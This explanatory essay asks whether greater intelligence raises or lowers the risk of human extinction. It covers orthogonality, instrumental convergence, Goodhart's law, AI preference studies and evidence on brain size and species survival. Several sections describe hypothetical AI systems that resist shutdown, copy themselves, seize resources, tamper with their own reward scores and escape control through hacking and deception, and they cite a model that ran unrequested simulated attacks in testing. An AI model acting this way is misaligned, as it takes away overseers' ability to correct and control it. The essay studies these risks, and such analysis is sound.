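# Does greater intelligence raise or lower the risk of human extinction?

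## What does it mean to ask whether intelligence makes extinction more likely?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered plagues and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Human intelligence made all of these dangers possible, but it would also let people spot a large asteroid years ahead and deflect it. People disagree about whether more intelligence would, on balance, make extinction more likely, and they often misunderstand each other because they mean different kinds of intelligence, or the intelligence of different people or machines.

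### The terms

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most later writers start from this definition. Extinction alone would be a poor definition of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is to die out early. People could also survive and still lose their potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from a permanent loss of human influence over civilization's direction.

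The definition excludes many atrocities. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's scheme puts genocide in a lesser category because it destroys one people but not the species. So a change could make the world far crueller without changing existential risk.

Bostrom uses "risk" to mean the best estimate people can make with what they know. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could rule out the disaster at the time. On this view, learning more can lower a risk even if nothing else changes.

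Intelligence, or cognitive capacity, is the ability to solve problems that depend on thinking, such as predicting, planning and inventing. The blogger tsvibt, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA, meaning large increases in human intelligence), defines it broadly in the essay *HIA and X-risk part 2*, including wisdom, good judgement and political charisma but not kindness or conscientiousness. tsvibt adds that in practice intelligence will mean IQ, because IQ is what people can measure and therefore raise. The claim that smarter people handle dangerous things more wisely is partly true by definition if intelligence includes wisdom, but it is a factual claim that could be false if intelligence means IQ.

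An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an organisation or a machine, and its goals are the outcomes it tries to bring about. A goal that seems harmless can be dangerous when a very intelligent agent pursues it. Bostrom imagines someone asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. To solve it, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

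Competitive incentives are the rewards and penalties an agent faces because it has rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some of its models these filters make up close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor that drops its filters saves that money. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, even though both would be better off cooperating.

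Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach. An engineer with a large salary from an AI company who finds every warning about AI unconvincing may be doing this, or the warnings may be weak, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do.

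### Whose capacity grows

If one person becomes much more capable, usually nothing terrible happens, and the person may cure a disease. The exceptions are people like Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei uses him to show that intelligence makes the rare attacker more dangerous and harder to catch.

If everyone becomes more capable, so do the people who catch attackers. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that societies normally keep order because a large majority restrains the few who break its moral rules. A technology that only a few people hold lets them escape that restraint, but one that everybody holds also strengthens the majority. The argument is strongest for offences that the majority can see coming and stop, and weaker where a single success is enough to ruin everyone.

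The effect is different again when only one rival becomes more intelligent. Bostrom describes two evenly matched states that both acquire advanced nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules. Each has a strong incentive to keep adding weapons and a strong incentive to strike first. If one state's weapons designers then pull ahead, the other state has a new reason to hurry or to attack while it still can, even if nobody involved is stupid or malicious.

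Institutions can gain capacity without any individual becoming smarter. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. A regulator with the staff and software to screen every such order would close that gap. But political institutions move slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts their pace with that of AI, which went in four years from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies.

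With a machine, capacity and power can be almost completely separate. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a high score on a reasoning test is little evidence of danger until you know what the system can act on: whether it works without supervision, what tools and money it can reach, which decisions people have handed to it, and how it interacts with other systems. A brilliant model that only answers questions may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that runs part of a power grid, though the brilliant one can still do harm if people follow its advice.

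### Four routes from capacity to risk

Greater intelligence, whoever has it, can change what agents are able to do, what they foresee, how well they coordinate, and possibly what they want.

Intelligence most obviously affects extinction risk by changing what agents can do, and new abilities can raise the risk even when nobody intends harm. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead produced a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. But new abilities also include new defences. For example, a rocket that could carry a nuclear bomb to an incoming asteroid relies on the same physics as a missile.

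Foresight mostly helps. In tsvibt's example, someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood looks at the first thousand cases of a new disease, sees how fast it is spreading, and knows at once how frightened to be and how soon. But foresight has limits, and Bostrom notes that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

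That was a failure of coordination, and the effect of intelligence on coordination is harder to judge. *Our research*, a page from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, lists both new weapons of mass destruction and better collective decision-making among the possible results of a sudden acceleration in machine intelligence. Both could arrive around the same time, and which came first would matter a great deal. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a reason to expect the danger to come first. Progress on AGI depends on difficult ideas, which clever people supply, while regulation may depend more on persuading the public and politicians, which extra cleverness may speed up much less.

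The last route is only a possibility. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, making an agent smarter doesn't guarantee better goals. tsvibt holds that human values depend partly on understanding, so better thinking could improve them.

### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows why these routes do not settle the question by themselves. Let *a* be the chance, in a given year, that someone has a capability that could cause an existential catastrophe. Let *b* be the chance that, if the capability is there, someone misuses or mishandles it badly enough to cause the catastrophe. The yearly risk *r* is then:

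*r* = *a* × *b*

Greater capacity tends to raise *a*, because people invent more, and to lower *b*, because they foresee more and organise themselves better. tsvibt's picture of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength illustrates this. The strength raises *a*, and the child is dangerous without the self-control that would lower *b*.

Suppose *a* starts at 2% and *b* at 10%. Then *r* is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.20% a year. Now the population becomes more intelligent, *a* doubles to 4%, and *b* falls to 6%. The new risk is 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0024, or 0.24%. The risk rises even though *b* falls by four percentage points and *a* rises by only two, because *r* depends on the factor by which each one changes. Since *a* doubles, *b* has to fall by more than half, to below 5%, for the population to end up safer. If *b* fell to 4% instead, the yearly risk would be 0.16%, and the same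 gain in intelligence would make extinction less likely.

| | *a* | *b* | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 2% | 10% | 0.20% | about 18% |
| After it, with a modest fall in *b* | 4% | 6% | 0.24% | about 21% |
| After it, with a larger fall in *b* | 4% | 4% | 0.16% | about 15% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values. The last column assumes that the yearly risk stays constant for a hundred years, which can mislead because a population with a higher yearly risk can have a lower total risk if it ends the danger sooner. If a smarter population ran a risk of 0.24% a year but needed only fifty years to build defences that ended the danger, its total risk would be about 11%, compared with 18% for the slower population that stayed exposed for the full century.

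We can multiply *a* by *b* even if they are not independent, because *b* is a probability conditional on the capability existing. Sienicki and Sienicki use the same rule when they multiply the chance of a civilization-scale AI catastrophe by the chance that humanity then fails to avoid a permanent loss. They warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into a single score. A zero for any factor would make the whole score zero, but a system with no autonomy can still do great damage for a malicious user.

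The formula *r* = *a* × *b* has no term for losses that happen without a catastrophe, for instance if people gradually hand decisions to machines and find that they can no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki include a separate term for such losses. The formula also leaves out natural hazards, but these matter less. On Bostrom's figures, a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, a chance of about 0.0002% a year, and it would probably take a larger one to cause human extinction.

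A more serious problem is that capacity can increase *b*. Amodei reasons that mass killing requires both ability and motive, and that few people have both. Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. An AI system that could guide anyone through the work would give the ability to people who now have only the motive. If each person able to start a plague had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the yearly chance that at least one did so would be about 0.1% with a thousand such people and about 63% with a million. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work and may not find disease an appealing weapon. He considers this flimsy protection, since one exception would be enough.

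### Believing in a risk and acting on it

How far *b* falls depends on what people do about a danger. They usually have to believe in it before they act, and many don't. Amodei writes that a wide range of the people AI regulation would burden doubt that AI systems could escape human control, or that AI will ever be powerful enough for this to matter. Some of this doubt may be honest disagreement about weak evidence, and some may be motivated reasoning or what Bostrom calls an aversion to thinking seriously about a depressing topic. tsvibt hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop, since few of them want to die, but concedes that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs. He expects this to happen more easily when a danger seems abstract and far away.

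People can hold this belief without acting on it. The business news site Quartz read Amodei's essay as arguing that the prize is so large that nobody inside the AI race can be trusted to slow down, even if the risks are enormous. An executive could understand the danger perfectly and still press on, because a rival would otherwise take the prize. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a chain in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide and then intervene. Intelligence plainly helps people detect and understand a problem, but it is much less clear that it helps them decide and intervene.

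The distinction between believing in a danger and acting on that belief changes what one would want to fix. If 80% of the people in charge of a dangerous technology believe in the danger, but only a quarter of those believers hold back, then 20% of the whole group holds back. Convincing every doubter would raise the figure to 25%, while changing the incentives so that half of the existing believers hold back would raise it to 40%. These numbers are again invented, and if there were few believers but most of them held back, convincing doubters would help more. People can also act without believing in the danger, since a law that requires every AI company to keep its safety filters also binds managers who think the danger is imaginary.

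## Does becoming smarter change what an agent wants?

Greater foresight lowers the chance of a catastrophe only if the agent wants to avoid it. Most people want to avoid human extinction because they would die too. A machine might not care either way, and philosophers disagree about whether greater intelligence would make it care.

### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard argument that becoming smarter would not change what an agent wants. He takes intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end, which an agent can use to pursue any goal. A chess program, for example, would search just as well for losing moves if its programmers reversed the scoring. This is his argument for the orthogonality thesis, which concerns final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. As an example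 of such a goal, Bostrom imagines a very intelligent machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on an island.

The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they choose, though Bostrom does think sand-counting would be easier to build in than human values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to switching from this modest claim to a much stronger one that makes hostile AI seem likely. The objection is fair, because the thesis gives no probability of disaster.

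### Means that suit almost any goal

Bostrom expects many intelligent agents with quite different final goals to pursue the same means, an idea called instrumental convergence. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. These raise an agent's chances of reaching nearly any goal that lies in the future, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice this.

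In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) had already reached a similar list from a different argument. He argues that a system with goals will study how it works and improve itself, then state its goals precisely as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) and act more and more like the rational agent of economic theory. Such an agent protects itself and gathers resources. For example, he expects a chess-playing robot to resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls these tendencies drives, and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them.

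In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess while it is off. He writes that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic, while adults in his audiences have stood up, red in the face, to object.

The argument that most agents will seek survival, stable goals, intelligence and resources has exceptions. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself, so the survival of one particular machine may matter little to it. An agent may also gain by changing its goals, for instance if others will only deal with an agent that truly values keeping its promises. Intelligence may not be worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. And an agent with equally powerful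 rivals may not benefit from grabbing resources.

But an agent with a modest goal might still keep gathering resources. Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32, gathering resources for more checks indefinitely if no other action seemed more useful.

### What a fixed goal leaves out

If an agent's capacity grows while its goals stay fixed, it will have fewer accidents that damage what it cares about. It will also get better at reaching its goals at the expense of things it doesn't care about.

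*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases. An early version might make clumsy mistakes, such as sending vaccines to the wrong towns. These mistakes would set back its goal as well as harm patients, so a smarter version would make fewer of them and save lives. A still smarter one might notice that recorded cases fall when clinics stop testing. An extremely capable one might conclude that the surest method is to eliminate all life, which would bring the prevalence to zero. The goal is the same in every version. The people who set it wanted humans alive and healthy but mentioned only disease, and that omission was harmless while the system could lower the prevalence only by curing people.

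Suppose an incompetent man wants to burn down a theatre. He has a 30% chance of burning himself first and a 1% chance of destroying the theatre. If he became much cleverer, his chance of burning himself first might fall to 2%, and his chance of destroying the theatre might rise to 20%.

More capacity is bad from the start in the arsonist's case, but in the disease system it is good for a long while before it becomes terrible, so years of good results from that system would be weak evidence that the next version was safe. If people's goals were as fixed as the arsonist's, making them smarter would not help either. This is one reason some people propose moral enhancement, which would change people's dispositions directly.

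### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks stories like these confuse intelligence with ambition. Michael Shermer, who collects the sceptics' arguments in Skeptic, quotes Pinker's charge that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. On this view, evolution gave some people a desire to rule others, but machines did not evolve that way, so a machine could be superb at solving problems without wanting to take over anything.

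Bostrom agrees that an artificial mind need not inherit human motives such as concern about rivals or reputation. But instrumental convergence does not depend on inherited urges. A robot described in Scientific American has a single instruction, to fetch coffee. It can't do that when it is off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch. Power over people could become useful to it for the same reason.

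Pinker is still right that intelligence alone does not create ambition. A system with no goals has no reason to seize anything, and neither does one that can finish its task in five minutes with what it already has. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that the usefulness of extra resources or continued operation depends on the system and its constraints, so not every capable AI must seek power.

Pinker also finds the stories self-refuting, because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet so stupid that it causes havoc by misunderstanding a simple request. This is a good objection to stories about misunderstanding, but the disease system might understand exactly what the doctors meant. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI may realise that it is acting against people's wishes "and simply not care", because its plan still scores highest on its actual goal.

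Pinker's other objection is that people would have to be idiots to hand over control without testing the system first, but tests can miss a wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The agent collected the coin when it was in its usual place at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, because that was the goal it had learned. Nobody could have seen this from the agent's behaviour while the coin stayed in its usual place.

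### One word for two kinds of intelligence

If an AI could understand what people meant, one might expect it to ask whether its goal was a good one. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, build their objection on this. They reconstruct the usual argument for AI risk as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
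- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think an AI would escape human control only if it had general intelligence of the human kind, but more than humans have. They think intelligence is compatible with any goal only if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between these two premises, the conclusion that AI poses an extinction risk does not follow.

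Müller and Cannon draw a comparison with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They then imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the frightening stories, such a machine works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To reach that conclusion, it has to think about more than the game, as the general thinks about more than the battle. They see no reason why a machine that can think of killing everyone couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

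The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could consider a new goal and still reject it. To decide whether the new goal is better, the machine needs a standard, and its standard is its old goal. A machine that wants paperclips and considers protecting ecosystems instead will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, so it will nearly always keep its goal. Häggström adds that intelligence also involves not believing false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a very intelligent Go machine would not believe that it is.

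He allows for odd exceptions. A stronger machine could threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine adopted a new goal, and offer to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The paperclip machine would then give up its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström's reply answers the charge of ambiguity, because broad skill at finding means is enough to make a machine hard to control and gives it a reason to protect its goal. But the reply assumes that the machine has one definite final goal and knows what it is. Häggström himself observes that people are often unsure what they ultimately want and try out different aims. An AI system with goals as muddled as ours might revise them as Müller and Cannon expect, but it could just as easily revise them for the worse.

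### Could a smarter agent discover what is right?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. If they are correct, a sufficiently rational agent might discover these moral facts and act on them. Shermer uses the philosopher Peter Singer's image of an escalator of reason to describe how an agent that starts by reasoning about its own interests may end up caring about others, because reasoning involves looking for rules that apply to everyone.

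Bostrom answers by separating intelligence from rationality. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning his life around this preference. Similarly, a machine might be superb at prediction and planning but lack the ability to grasp moral facts. This defence depends partly on how Bostrom defines intelligence, and a moral realist could answer that a mind able to understand everything else would be unlikely to miss morality.

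Häggström shows that the realist needs three claims to be true: moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them will be moved to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If someone gave the first a probability of 50%, and each later claim 50% on the assumption that the earlier ones held, the probability that all three are true would be 12.5%. Häggström is sceptical that they are but concedes that, if they were, most of his own case would fail, because it assumes that a machine can go on wanting only paperclips.

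Even then, people might not be safe. Häggström recounts that Bostrom has considered whether the true morality might be hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter. A machine that obeyed it would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best design for that. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and giving the machine nearly everything else.

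Häggström also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent that reflects on its goals might settle at one of a limited number of end points. In that case, designers could not choose its goals freely, but they could start the agent near a good end point.

The science writer Michael Chorost, whom Shermer also quotes, offers a more practical version of the escalator. He expects AI systems to learn morality because they will have to bargain with people and will meet resistance when they behave badly. This gives a machine a reason to behave well as long as people can resist. Bengio and colleagues argue that bargains among humans usually last because neither side can be sure of winning a fight. A machine that became certain of winning would no longer have that reason, and would keep the bargain only if it had come to value doing so.

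### A capable system without goals

Bengio and colleagues therefore expect AI systems that pursue goals to become more dangerous as they become more capable. Escaping human control takes skills like hacking and deception, so a more capable system is more likely to succeed, and it can do more damage afterwards. It will also exploit any flaw in its instructions more thoroughly. They illustrate this with an apocryphal factory that had a quota for the number of nails and made an enormous number of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, it made huge nails that were just as useless.

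The mechanism is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In an invented example, a system that scores *x* on the measure produces a benefit to people of *x* − *x*²/10. A weak system that scores 5 produces a benefit of 2.5, a stronger one that scores 10 produces none, and one that scores 15 does harm of 7.5. The benefit would not fall this way if the measure captured everything people wanted. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a measure, since it would have to rule out every unacceptable way of succeeding.

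They also worry that AI systems could take control of their own rewards. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown bear can take the fish. Similarly, an AI system that seeks reward could overwrite the computer memory that holds its reward score. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off or undoing the change. AI models have already shown weak forms of such tampering in artificial tests. Competition between companies and countries also favours systems that act more independently.

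They propose building a highly capable system with no goals of its own, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A doctor could ask how likely a treatment was to shrink a tumour, and the system would give an estimate without trying to shrink the tumour or bring about any other outcome.

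More computing power should make such a system safer, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probability given the evidence, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. The system could also estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance were too high. Forecasts can still influence events, as when an election prediction changes how people vote. To limit this, Bengio and colleagues would have the system answer as if it did not exist.

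Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal and telling it what happened after each step. The goals would then come from the user, so the design would still need security measures and laws governing its use.

### What tests of AI models show

These arguments are about machines that have goals, and it is not obvious that today's AI models have any. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals by writing 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and made each model choose the one it preferred. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first.

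They then checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average value μ and some random variation σ², and the chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is:

*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 on average, *y* is worth 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent that model's preferences are.

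Larger models had more coherent preferences. They were more decisive, and they less often preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

A model's ranking of outcomes can be coherent and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued AIs above humans. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, even in situations the training had not covered. This fits the orthogonality thesis, at least over a small range, because the model's values changed through different training, not greater intelligence. But these findings come from hypothetical questions that forced the model to choose. A model might rank outcomes consistently because it interprets the questions well, yet do nothing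 to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

Tests of behaviour provide more relevant evidence. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested simulated attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Successive models differ in many ways besides capability, so capability may not explain the difference in their behavior. Their developers may change the training data, the tasks that earn reward and the amount of safety training, all at once. A newer model may also behave better than the one before because developers trained it against faults they had already found. Whether the newer model behaves better or worse, the comparison doesn't show what greater capability would have done by itself. To find that out, researchers would have to train models of different sizes on the same data with the same rewards.

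Even a carefully matched comparison could mislead, because the rate of completed attacks depends on a model's skill as well as its inclination to attack. Suppose two models each attempt a forbidden attack in 20% of runs, but the older one succeeds in a quarter of its attempts and the newer one in three quarters. The newer model would complete the attack in 15% of runs and the older one in 5%, although they were equally inclined to try.

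## Has intelligence helped species to survive?

Animals with widely differing problem-solving abilities have been evolving and dying out for more than 500 million years, so biology offers a much longer record than AI does of how intelligence affects survival. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) concludes from this record that the survival value of general intelligence is unproven and may be negative. By general intelligence he means flexible thinking that works across many kinds of problem, unlike a specialised skill such as a bat's echolocation. He argues that the longest-lasting forms of life have had no general intelligence, that clever species did no better than others in mass extinctions, and that only general intelligence has ever led a species to endanger itself.

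### The oldest lineages

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and have changed little in that time. Klotz also lists sharks (over 400 million years), crocodilians (roughly 250 million) and cyanobacteria, the microbes that gave the atmosphere its oxygen (at least 2.7 billion). He measures success by persistence because he thinks people are biased towards ranking species by what people do well, just as a cheetah might rank them by speed.

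But this comparison is between one species and whole lineages. A lineage is a line of descent that can include many species, and it lasts as long as any of them survives. The 450 million years for horseshoe crabs cover several genera rather than a single species. A fairer comparison would use mammals, which are more than 200 million years old, nearly as old as the crocodilians.

Biologists have often assumed that about one in a million species goes extinct each year, which would give the average species a million years. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, argue that the true rate is substantially lower, so species would last longer. Even at the higher rate, about 74% of species would reach humanity's present age of 300,000 years, so our survival to date is only weak evidence that intelligence helps or hurts survival.

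The list of long-lived lineages also suffers from survivorship bias. Suppose that 1,000 lineages without intelligence each had a 1% chance of lasting 400 million years. About ten would survive, and anyone who looked only at those ten would think that lacking intelligence was very safe. Klotz acknowledges this bias but answers that some unintelligent lineages have at least managed to last, while no generally intelligent one has. That is true, but general intelligence first appeared 300,000 years ago, so no lineage could have had it for long enough.

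### Mass extinctions

A better test would compare how clever and less clever species fared in the same disaster, and Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments of this kind. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. The surviving mammals had modest brains, and mammals evolved larger ones only afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. Across mass extinctions, the most consistent predictor of survival was how wide an area a group occupied. Klotz considers it significant that palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the factors that mattered.

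It may be missing partly because few people have looked for it. And no animal alive during those disasters had anything like human intelligence, so their fates can't show how a species with it would have done. Humans also have two of the traits that did help, since they live on every continent and eat almost anything. Klotz himself credits flexible thinking with getting people into deserts, tundra and remote islands. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, counts this range as a major protection, because to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all these environments. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it.

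An intelligent species might even prevent the disaster. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his argument, since no other kind of species could deflect an asteroid. He replies that nobody has yet deflected one that threatened Earth, and that any such benefit must be weighed against the new dangers that intelligence creates.

### Is it better to be smart?

*A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996) was about whether it was worth searching for alien civilizations. Sagan, an astronomer, held that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr, a biologist, thought that the history of life on Earth contradicted this. He estimated that there had been as many as 50 billion species. Only one of them became intelligent enough to found a civilization, whereas eyes evolved independently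 scores of times.

Mayr suggested two possible reasons why high intelligence is rare. Natural selection might not favour it at all, or it might be extraordinarily difficult to acquire because brains use so much energy and human babies are helpless while their brains grow. Only the first reason would support Klotz. If the second is right, high intelligence could be rare and still protect any species that acquired it.

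Sagan replied that Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion can be applied to other planets only if it is fair to generalise from Earth, and if it is fair, then a planet with life does produce a technological species, with billions of years to spare. Klotz also generalises from Earth. He notes that humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons, and suggests that any intelligent species might follow a similar path to self-destruction. But humans are his only case, and they have not died out. He adds, as speculation, that the apparent silence of the universe would make sense if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves, but it would make just as much sense if Mayr was right and they hardly ever evolve.

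Sagan put the chance of a civilization-destroying asteroid impact in the next century at about 1 in 2,000. He argued that any civilization that lasts long enough will face one, so the long-lived ones must have learned to track and destroy asteroids. Mayr objected that surviving an impact would not select for skill in electronics. His point about evolution is fair, but Sagan's argument depends only on civilizations without a defence eventually disappearing.

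### Bigger brains in birds and mammals

Biologists have only one technological species to study, but they can get more cases by comparing animals with larger and smaller brains. Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, and other animals are far from developing advanced technology. Still, these comparisons can show whether greater cognitive capacity tends to help species survive.

Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, collected yearly death rates for adult birds in 303 wild populations of 224 species. Because big animals have big brains, they compared each species' brain size with the size expected for its body weight. They also accounted for the tendency of related species, and birds of the same region, to have similar death rates. Species with relatively large brains had lower death rates. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Big brains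 better for birds* (2007), between 6% and 12% of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35% of willow ptarmigans and 50% of spruce grouse, which weigh about the same but have much smaller brains.

The usual explanation is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that flexible behaviour helps an animal find new food or avoid predators when conditions change. The researchers cautioned that they had no unambiguous proof of this. Comparing species can't rule out that some other difference between cockatoos and grouse explains the result, so experiments are useful. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, researchers exposed guppies from large-brained and small-brained breeding lines to predators. Large-brained females survived 13.5% longer, but brain size made no difference to males. *The quick are the dead* followed 154 pheasants after their release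 into the wild and found that slower learners, judged by how quickly they reversed a learned association, were more likely to survive.

Long individual lives don't guarantee that a species will last. A species that loses half its adults every year can keep its numbers steady if it raises enough young, but large brains tend to slow reproduction. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, cite a breeding experiment in which large-brained guppies had 19% fewer offspring than small-brained ones.

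Their own study covered 474 mammal species. They scored each species' vulnerability from 0 (least concern) to 4 (critically endangered), using its status on the Red List, the international register of threatened species. They then used path analysis, a method that tests chains of possible causes, to separate any direct effect of brain size on vulnerability from effects through other traits. The analysis also accounted for body size and shared ancestry.

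Mammals with relatively large brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both traits were associated with greater vulnerability to extinction. Once the researchers accounted for these traits, brain size itself had no clear link with vulnerability across the whole sample. But among primates, larger brains were also directly linked to greater vulnerability. *Slowly but Surely*, a 2025 study of primates, however, found that larger brains improve the survival of the young, which could make up for some of the slow breeding.

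Klotz takes the mammal study as evidence that intelligence can help an individual while endangering its species. But the danger in that study comes largely from people. Of the 474 species, 228 suffered from hunting or other direct exploitation, and a slow-breeding species can't easily replace the animals that hunters kill. Before humans dominated the planet, larger brains may have helped species as well as individuals. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Eric Abelson's study of carnivores over the past 40 million years. For most of them, a doubling of brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time, although it made little difference to the largest tenth. Abelson found the opposite pattern in living mammals, and he attributes the change to humans.

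So these studies are better evidence that a very intelligent species endangers other species than that it endangers itself. That offers little reassurance to people, who may soon share the planet with more capable machines. But slow breeding would not be a problem for the machines.

### Natural and self-made risk

Klotz's "existential risk paradox" concerns dangers that a species creates for itself. Humans have produced nuclear weapons and may produce engineered pandemics, while horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years without creating any such danger. He thinks this follows from the nature of general intelligence, because the reasoning that led to quantum physics also led to nuclear arsenals. No other animal could have caused a nuclear war, but his broader claim that no other survival strategy has ever threatened its own species is hard to check, since an animal that destroyed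 its own food supply long ago might have left little evidence of it.

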